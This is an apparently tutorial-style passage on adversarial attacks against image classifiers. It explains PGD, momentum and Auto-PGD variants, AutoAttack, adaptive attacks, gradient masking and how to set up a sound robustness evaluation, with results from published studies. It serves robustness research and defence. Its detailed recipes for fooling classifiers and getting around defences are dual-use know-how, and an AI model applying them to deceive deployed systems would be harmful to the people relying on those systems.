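If the run continues, it reaches (1, −1) at step 4 and stays there, because another step would lead to (1.5, −1.5) and the projection would return it to (1, −1). This point is the true maximum. The loss is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its highest value must lie at a corner, and the other three corners have lower losses of 0.2, 0.2 and −2.2.

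### What restarts, step size and number of steps do

PGD does not reach the maximum from every starting point. Suppose the same attack starts at a random point, (−0.6, 0.7). The gradient there is (0.3, 0.8), so the step leads to (−0.1, 1.2), and the projection moves it back to (−0.1, 1), where the loss is 0.2. Along this edge of the ball, the gradient for δ₁ is zero and the gradient for δ₂ points out of the ball. The run fails because no later step changes the image.

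With a step size of 0.5, about 11% of random starts in this example get stuck on that edge. Restarts help because two independent runs both fail only about 1.3% of the time. This works only if the starts are random, because every run from the original image would follow the same path.

Fewer starts also get stuck when the steps are larger. The share is 18% with extremely small steps, 5% with a step size of 1, and zero with a step size of 2, the full width of the ball. A large step can move the attack from a poor region to a better one, but the attack then cannot settle on a maximum that lies between the points it reaches. Croce and Hein describe this as a trade-off between exploring the ball and refining the best point found so far.

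The number of steps limits how far the attack can move each pixel value. A random start can place a value at one end of its allowed range when the best value is at the other end, a distance of 2ε. T · α must therefore be at least 2ε for every value to be able to cross the range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 gray levels and steps of 2. Seven steps cover at most 14 gray levels, slightly less than the full width of 16, while 20 steps cover up to 40, which allows for changes of direction.

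Beyond that distance, extra steps help less and less. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps do not give better final results. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

Mądry and colleagues varied both the steps and the restarts on an adversarially trained MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale:

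| Steps per run | Runs | Most gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Running PGD for longer and restarting it more times each found adversarial examples that the other missed. The 20 short runs together found more of them than the one long run, but they could compute up to eight times as many gradients, so the comparison does not show that restarts work better than longer runs for the same amount of compute.

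### Why a fixed step can bounce

A run can also fail by moving back and forth between the same points. Suppose the loss is

L = δ₁ − (δ₂ − 0.2)²

with the same limits of −1 and 1, and the attack succeeds when L exceeds 0.98. The maximum is 1, at the point (1, 0.2) on the edge of the ball. From the origin with a step size of 0.5, PGD visits (0.5, 0.5) and then (1, 0). There the gradient for δ₂ is positive, so the next point is (1, 0.5). At (1, 0.5) it is negative, so PGD returns to (1, 0). The loss alternates between 0.96 and 0.91, and the attack never succeeds.

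Once a plain PGD run returns to an earlier point, more steps cannot help, because each point depends only on the one before it and the run repeats the same path forever. Doldo and colleagues often saw such cycles when they attacked images that withstood the attack, and some cycles were longer than the two-point one in this example. Cycles of four or more points were less common on ImageNet models than on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. A tester can detect a cycle and stop the run early without changing its result.

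They found cycles only on the boundary of the ball. One likely reason is that when a model is robust at a given budget, its nearest adversarial example may lie just outside the ball. The gradient then keeps pointing towards that example, the projection keeps pulling the image back, and the signed steps overshoot on either side of the closest allowed point. High dimension also contributes, because most of the ball's volume lies near its boundary.

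A smaller step size can break the cycle. In the example, halving the step size at (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.25), where the loss is 0.9975 and the attack succeeds. A random start also helps, because it shifts the set of values that δ₂ can reach in steps of 0.5. About 57% of random starts would succeed here with the original step size.

Croce and Hein automated the first remedy in Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Gazo and colleagues, 2019) instead bases the step size on the probability the model assigns to the target label. Steps are largest when that probability is near zero and smallest once it reaches 0.5.

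### BIM, I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM

The multi-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2016 is called both the "basic iterative method" (BIM) and "iterative FGSM" (I-FGSM). It starts at the original image, takes signed steps and clips after each one. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one gray level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 gray levels and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule so that the image could reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable.

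Mądry and colleagues used the same update in 2017 but started from a random point in the ball and could repeat the run from new points. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes PGD from I-FGSM by this random start, which also makes the projection necessary. I-FGSM can avoid clipping to the ball by using a step size of ε/T, because T such steps from the centre cannot go further than ε. With the same step size, a run that starts near the edge can leave the ball.

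Many authors do not follow this distinction. Doldo and colleagues and the MIT lecture notes both start PGD at the original image. The PGD function in the attack library torchattacks lets users turn the random start on or off. Wu and colleagues entered a competition that rewarded the smallest successful perturbation, so the attack they call PGD is an ℓ2 attack with no projection onto a ball. To make a PGD result reproducible, a paper therefore needs to state the starting point, the norm and the budget.

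Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients to I-FGSM. Their momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) starts with a running total m₀ = 0 and updates it at every step:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + g / ‖g‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

Here g is the gradient at xₜ, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total remains. The size of g can vary greatly from step to step, so dividing it by the sum of its absolute values gives each gradient a comparable weight in the total. With μ = 0, the attack is ordinary I-FGSM. Suppose instead that μ = 1 and the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, then −1, then −1, in arbitrary units. The running total is 3, then 2, then 1, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel value at all three steps, whereas I-FGSM would lower it at the second and third.

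Dong and colleagues wanted to make transfer attacks stronger. They computed examples on an ordinary Inception v3 classifier and tested them on that model and on others trained for ImageNet:

| Model under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
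| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

The table gives success rates, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. I-FGSM succeeds more often than FGSM on the model whose gradients it uses, but less often on every other model in the table. Dong and colleagues explain this as a kind of overfitting, in which I-FGSM climbs to a nearby maximum specific to that model. Momentum carries the search past some of these maxima and raises the transfer success rate well above that of FGSM.

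I-FGSM already succeeded on every image in the white-box tests, so those results do not show whether momentum strengthens the attack when the tester has the model's own gradients. For transfer attacks, Dong and colleagues also averaged the logits of several models and attacked the average, which worked better than averaging the models' probabilities or losses.

### The same search in training

In adversarial training, PGD carries out the inner maximisation in the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, and the weight updates carry out the outer minimisation. Each training step has three parts:

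1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Keep the weights θ fixed and run PGD on each image to find a perturbation δ\*.
3. Keep δ\* fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on the altered images: θ ← θ − η∇θL(θ, x + δ\*, y), where η is the learning rate.

The third part needs a justification because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, and the update ignores this dependence. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies ignoring it if the loss changes smoothly with the weights and there is a single worst perturbation. The gradient of the highest loss then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation.

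As a one-weight example, suppose the loss is L = θδ, where the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. The highest loss over δ is |θ|. At θ = 3, the worst perturbation is δ\* = 1. With δ\* held fixed, the derivative of θδ\* with respect to θ is 1, which is also the derivative of |θ| at θ = 3.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Many have components with sharp corners, where the gradient is undefined. PGD may also find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land on a corner, and that a local maximum is the highest point within some smaller region, so the theorem applies to that region. The weight update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but may not lower it at a worse one elsewhere in the ball. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

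In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", Madry et al. did not restart PGD within a training step, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. They used seven PGD steps to train the CIFAR-10 network and 20 for their hardest test.

A model learns from the adversarial examples found during training, so a weak search limits the robustness it gains. This is why training with FGSM can leave a model with no robustness to PGD. A model trained with PGD can also have limited robustness, because its weights have adapted to one version of the search. A tester therefore needs a stronger search than the one used in training, with more steps, more restarts or a different loss.

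## Why FGSM and PGD became the standard baselines

A baseline attack has to be fast enough to run on every model and strong enough to give a meaningful result. FGSM requires the least computation of any gradient attack. PGD requires more, but it takes only a few lines of code and has few settings. On ordinary networks, PGD also finds most of the adversarial examples that more elaborate attacks find. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about how far this is true of other networks.

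### Failing and surviving FGSM

FGSM alone can often show that an undefended network is not robust at a given perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only on unaltered images, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as a minimum test and says that a model that fails it is not robust in any meaningful sense.

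Withstanding FGSM is very weak evidence that a defence is robust. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence, tested only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform gray, so the classifier must give every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. FGSM misses this attack because it shifts pixel values by the full ε instead of stopping at gray.

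PGD is also fast against an undefended model if it stops at the first success. With a perturbation budget of 4 gray levels and a step size of 1, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Most of PGD's extra computation goes to images that are hard to fool, and FGSM is least informative on those images.

### The claim of a universal first-order adversary

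Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is "universal" among first-order attacks, which use only the values and gradients of the loss. They meant that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to every other first-order attack.

Their main evidence was an experiment on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and ran it until the loss levelled off, both on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. But the final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees, so PGD had found many separate maxima with similar losses.

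Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima of the loss than PGD. They considered resistance to such first-order attacks a reasonable standard of security, since first-order methods solve nearly all optimisation problems in machine learning. They compared this standard with the one in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

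Madry et al. also tested their adversarially trained networks against several attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 on CIFAR-10, where they range from 0 to 255. The Carlini–Wagner loss in the table is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

| White-box attack | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
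|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| Targeted attack | 92.7% (40 steps) | – |
| PGD, 20 runs of 100 steps | 89.3% | – |

This evidence suggests that the conjecture is true but does not prove it. Ten images are a small sample, and even 100,000 starting points cover very little of the ball, which has about 10²³⁶ corners for an MNIST image with 784 pixel values. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that much higher isolated maxima could exist. The results in the table are also less varied than they look, because the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss is PGD with a different objective. Restarts can still help when the final losses are similar, because a small rise in the loss can change the label.

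Later attacks on the MNIST network support a weaker version of the claim. Liu and Tsang (*Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, 2020) replaced the signed step with one that moves pixels further when their gradients are larger. They combined this with an existing attack in which the images in a batch influence each other's steps. With 50 restarts of 200 steps, the combined attack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.35%, compared with 89.49% for PGD. Other first-order attacks can therefore beat PGD, but this one did so by only about one percentage point.

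The conjecture does not cover attacks that work without gradients. Madry and colleagues expected these to be weaker because they use less information. Croce and Hein found an exception on the published MNIST network. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best of six versions of PGD reduced it only to 90.29%. On the published CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 53.10%, compared with about 45% for PGD.

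### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses of ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They designed Auto-PGD to remove the first. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
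- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After each halving, the search continues from the best point found so far. The first interval is the longest, which leaves time to explore the ball. Each update also includes momentum, weighting the new step by 0.75 and the previous movement by 0.25. The tester chooses only the number of steps, and the checkpoints scale with it.

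For the second weakness, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the DLR loss is −(4 − 2) / (4 − 1), or about −0.67. When the perturbation changes the logits to 2.5, 2.8 and 1, the loss rises to about 0.17. A positive value always means the predicted label is wrong.

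Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the predicted class nor the DLR loss. With cross-entropy, the same change pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so testers can't use it on a detector whose only labels are "real" and "generated".

### AutoAttack and the fall in published results

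Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks that search in different ways, and called the combination AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Part of AutoAttack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the correct label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
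| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random square changes and uses only the scores | Up to 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack, using the same settings for 49 deterministic models from published defences, lowered the originally reported robust accuracy by a median of about 4 percentage points, and by more than 30 points for eight models. The largest drop was on an MNIST model, from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack failed to lower the published figure for only one model, and its result there was within 0.03 points of that figure. The original test of that model had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

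Croce and Hein also ran fixed-step PGD and Auto-PGD on these models, giving each attack five runs of 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss. The selection below includes ordinary adversarially trained models and some with less common defences. The perturbation limit ε is 4 gray levels on ImageNet and about 8 on CIFAR-10, and fixed-step PGD uses a step size of ε/4.

| Defence | Reported | PGD | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
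|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.83% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| FGSM training with random start, CIFAR-10 (Wong and colleagues) | 46.06% | 45.93% | 45.60% | 43.21% |
| Adversarial training with extra data, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 61.86% | 61.47% | 59.53% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 33.38% | 31.4% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 66.79% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
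| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.10% | 67.77% | 26.93% |
| Replacement for the usual training loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 85.73% | 85.58% | 0.00% |

For the first four models, PGD comes within 4 points of AutoAttack, which is consistent with the idea that PGD is hard to beat on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For the last three, PGD misses adversarial examples for at least 30% of the test images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy does little better on these models, so adapting the step size does not solve the problem.

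Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the measured robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while switching from fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 1 or 2. Averaged over the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, accuracy against the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Against Auto-PGD, it was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR.

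The most robust MNIST model in the study has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so it overestimated the true value by at most 0.64 percentage points. PGD with a step size of ε/4 gave 95.23%. Most of the other models have no comparable lower bound, so the error in their AutoAttack estimates is unknown.

### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack runs the same way on every model, whereas a tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the papers that proposed these defences had included adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defended models.

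"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" re-evaluates thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper and code, hypothesised why the original attack might have failed, and wrote a new loss function to target the weakness. If the attack still failed, they revised it using what they had learned. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent. PGD is therefore a common starting point even when the standard version fails.

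One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, shows why the choice of attack matters. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump, and the gradient becomes useless. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered this to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%, while FAB found no adversarial examples.

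Accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack showed that the defence was weak without being tailored to it, but still overestimated its robustness by about 10 points.

### Is Auto-PGD really stronger than PGD?

Doldo and colleagues (2025) challenged the view that Auto-PGD had superseded fixed-step PGD. They compared the two on seven newer models from RobustBench, using cross-entropy and a budget of 8 gray levels. Auto-PGD had 500 steps per image in total, with five restarts. PGD started from the original image and took up to 500 steps of size ε/4, stopping early if it began to cycle. A second version of PGD used any remaining steps for random restarts.

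| Dataset and RobustBench model | Auto-PGD | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
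| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

PGD gave the lower and therefore better estimate for five of the seven models, in four cases by more than 7 points. However, Carmon2019 is also the model with extra training data in Croce and Hein's comparison, and the two sets of results differ for Auto-PGD. The results for fixed-step PGD are almost the same, at 61.86% and 62.02%, but for Auto-PGD with the same loss and total number of steps, Croce and Hein measured 61.47% and Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35%.

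Auto-PGD can therefore do much better on this model than the table shows. Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own implementation, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Until someone explains it, the other large gaps in the table are weak evidence that PGD is the stronger attack. The PGD results are still useful because they show that a fixed step size can give a competitive estimate on recent models.

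Their comparison with RobustBench is more convincing. Using up to 1,000 steps, they measured robust accuracies within 1% of RobustBench's AutoAttack results for four of five ImageNet models, though the differences were up to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that fixed-step PGD may give tighter estimates on datasets with larger images. Five ImageNet models are too few to establish this, and the gap was 3.8 points on the older ImageNet model in Croce and Hein's study.

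Doldo and colleagues suggest running PGD first, then using slower attacks only on the images where PGD fails. The other images need no further testing because PGD has already found adversarial examples for them.

### RobustBench since 2020

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, because a fixed public test encourages researchers to design defences against that test in particular. The leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy separately from the AutoAttack result and flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues also invite researchers to submit stronger attacks.

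AutoAttack remains the usual reference, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool. In Croce and Hein's 2020 study, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 8 gray levels was 59.53%. In an undated copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top two models, both from 2023, have 71.07% and 70.69%, and no other attack has lowered either figure. *Auto-ART* (2026) still calls the second model state of the art.

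Newer results suggest that an ensemble may not be necessary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) introduces BETA, a single attack that targets classification errors directly instead of increasing a substitute loss. It gives about the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack without restarts. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also points to single attacks that outperform AutoAttack. These results fit Croce and Hein's finding that the loss matters more than the step size. However, a single gradient attack would still have trouble with a model such as k-winners-take-all.

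*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different criticism, about realism. It reports that even simple detection methods catch almost all of AutoAttack's images at 8 gray levels, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. Easy detection matters for a system that screens its inputs, although an adaptive attacker would try to fool the screening too. It does not make AutoAttack a worse measure of the classifier on its own. The drop in effectiveness at higher resolutions is more relevant to measurement, because a less effective attack overestimates robustness.

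### Interpreting a published result

If a paper reports only FGSM, a large drop in accuracy is enough to show that the model is weak. High accuracy under the attack should not count as evidence of robustness, especially if the researchers trained the model with FGSM, which can cause catastrophic overfitting.

How far a PGD result can be trusted depends on the defence. For an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, a well-run PGD test usually gives a robust accuracy a few points above the AutoAttack figure. That is close enough to show that the model has some robustness, but not to rank models that are only a few points apart. If the defence changes the activation functions, uses randomness or relies on an unusual training loss, the PGD figure may be wrong by tens of points.

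Comparisons based only on PGD need similar caution. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. Accuracy fell less for Llama 3.2 Vision, which could mean that it is more robust or that PGD is less effective at finding its adversarial examples.

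An AutoAttack result is a better estimate, provided the paper used the standard version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests only a quarter of the images, which gives scores about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. Even that small difference could change the order of two closely ranked models if only one was tested with the shortened version.

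*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks, which follow the advice of Carlini and colleagues. They also recommend adaptive attacks, which AutoAttack does not provide. A high AutoAttack score for a new kind of defence is therefore a reason to try an adaptive attack, and it is worth checking whether anyone outside the team that proposed the defence has done so.

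## Choosing the settings and recognising a failed attack

A failed PGD run makes a model look robust, whatever the reason for the failure. A tester therefore has to give the search a fair chance and then check that it worked. The following settings are a reasonable start for an ordinary image classifier under an ℓ∞ limit:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
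| Step size α = ε/4 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Steps per run | 100, then 200 as a check | 100, then 200 as a check |
| Random starts | 10 | 10 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy and a margin loss | Cross-entropy and a margin loss |
| Images | All 10,000 test images | 1,000 random validation images |

### Budget and pixel scale

RobustBench uses the same two budgets, so a tester who adopts them can compare their results with published ones. Some papers use slightly different values. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 0.031, or about 7.9 gray levels.

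Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a range of budgets and plotting accuracy against them. An adversarial example found at 4 gray levels is also valid at 8, so at each larger budget the tester can save computation by attacking only the images that survived the smaller one.

Testers can easily apply a budget on the wrong scale. Many classifiers take normalised images, made by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. For ImageNet, this standard deviation is about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. If the tester adds a perturbation of 8/255 after normalisation, the original pixel value changes by only 0.225 × 8/255 = 1.8/255, which is 1.8 gray levels instead of the intended 8. The correct limit on the normalised scale is (8/255) / 0.225, or about 0.139.

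Clipping on the wrong scale makes the model look weaker than it is, because it changes many pixels by far more than the budget. With a mean of 0.45, normalised values run from −2 for black to about 2.4 for white. Clipping them to the range 0–1 limits the whole image to grey levels 115 to 172.

The simplest way to avoid both errors is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack handles only ordinary pixel values. The tester should also save the altered images, reload them and subtract the originals. The largest difference should be 8 gray levels for nearly every image on which the attack failed, and no image should exceed that. Running the model on the reloaded images shows whether rounding to whole gray levels has undone any successful attacks.

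A paper should state the pixel scale of its perturbation budget. Doldo and colleagues, for example, define the budget on images that are already preprocessed and scaled, so its size in gray levels depends on the preprocessing.

### Step size, steps and restarts

The step size of ε/4 has some experimental support. Croce and Hein compared ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum. Momentum with a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. A step size of 2ε worked best mainly on models with gradient masking, so a tester who finds that it beats ε/4 should suspect masking.

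With a step size of ε/4, PGD can cross the ball from one side to the other in eight steps. A run with too few steps for its step size cannot use the whole budget. For example, if a tester sets a budget of 8 gray levels but takes only five steps of 1, starting from the original image, no pixel value can change by more than 5 gray levels, so the effective budget is 5.

A random start does not solve the problem. A value that starts at −8 and should end at +8 needs 16 steps of one gray level. If the gradient signs stay constant, only about 31% of values can reach the end of their range in the direction of the gradient sign within five steps. Averaged over all values, PGD moves them 4.2 gray levels from the original in that direction, while FGSM moves every value by 8. PGD would then be weaker than FGSM on a nearly linear model.

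An attack needs at least enough steps to cross the ball of allowed perturbations, but it may need many more to converge. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, and Doldo and colleagues say the long-standing recommendation is at least 1,000. These numbers are upper limits for difficult images, and most successful attacks need far fewer steps.

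A practical rule is to keep doubling the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling. With a fixed step size, the tester can continue the existing runs from step 100 instead of starting again. Carlini and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker to a small number of steps, because hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

At least 10 random starts have reportedly worked well in earlier research. For example, if each start has a 20% chance of finding an adversarial example for a difficult image, ten starts have an 89% chance of finding at least one. The tester needs to run further starts only on images that no earlier start has broken. If the tenth start still breaks a noticeable number of images, the tester should add more starts.

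### The loss and rounding to zero

The cross-entropy loss can give PGD no direction to follow when the model is very confident. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

As the probability p_y of the correct class approaches 1, all the weights in this sum approach zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero.

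If the correct logit exceeds the next-highest one by 20, the probability of the second class is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. The smallest positive number in standard 16-bit arithmetic is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything smaller than half of this rounds to zero. The weights of the wrong classes therefore all become zero at a margin of about 17, since e⁻¹⁷·³ is about 2⁻²⁵. The weight of the correct class becomes zero earlier, at a margin of about 8, because p_y rounds to 1.

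When the wrong-class weights reach zero, the gradient is zero for every pixel, and so is its sign. PGD then leaves the image where it started, and the tester counts the image as robust. Averaging the loss over a batch makes this more likely because it divides each image's gradient by the batch size. With 128 images, the weights reach zero at a margin of about 12.5 instead of 17. Summing the loss avoids this division.

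In 32-bit arithmetic, the wrong-class weights round to zero at a margin of about 104, but the correct-class weight does so at about 17. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, recorded zero gradients at the softmax layer during 20-step PGD and traced them to 32-bit and tensor-float arithmetic. Changing from 16 to 32 bits therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

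A margin loss avoids the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy can produce when the model is confident, because it leaves out the softmax exponentials. The gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss always gives the highest wrong logit a weight of 1 and the correct logit a weight of −1, however confident the model is. Unlike the DLR loss, it also works with only two labels.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* shows how much the choice of loss function can affect an attack's success. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A 100-step PGD attack lowered this to 79.12% with cross-entropy and to 40.07% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. AutoAttack lowered it to 39.77%.

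Croce and Hein tested the same model and found that almost all gradient entries were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant does not change the predicted label, but it made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective. An automatic version divides the logits at every step by the current gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. With this change, the cross-entropy attack gave 40.15%.

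Neither cross-entropy nor the Carlini–Wagner loss always gives the stronger attack. In "Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors", the Carlini–Wagner loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 models and higher robust accuracy, by up to 0.97 points, on the other three. Croce and Hein found that the Carlini–Wagner loss could be up to 21% worse than the DLR loss on individual models. It is safest to run the attack with two losses and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

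### Images and reported figures

Croce and Hein used the whole test set for the smaller datasets and 1,000 validation images for ImageNet. A tester who uses only part of a test set should choose the images at random before running the attack. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the first 1,000 files in a list sorted by class would cover only 20 of its 1,000 classes.

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can count as successful even if it causes only a trivial error. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, and they therefore used targeted attacks with random target classes. A defender who claims robustness still has to test untargeted attacks, because they are easier to carry out.

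A test report should give the norm and budget, the step size, the number of steps and starts, the loss and the number of images. It should also give the clean accuracy and the accuracy against the most effective attack on each image. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and trained weights, noting that Athalye and colleagues had to spend five times as long rebuilding the defences in their study as evaluating them.

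### Gradient masking and its remedies

Even with good settings, PGD fails if the model's gradients do not show how to raise the loss. Training can cause this accidentally, as it does with some models trained on FGSM examples. Athalye and colleagues studied "obfuscated gradients", their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence. They distinguish three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the model is not differentiable or because the arithmetic is unstable.
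- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence changes the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with unproven claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not disprove their claimed robustness.

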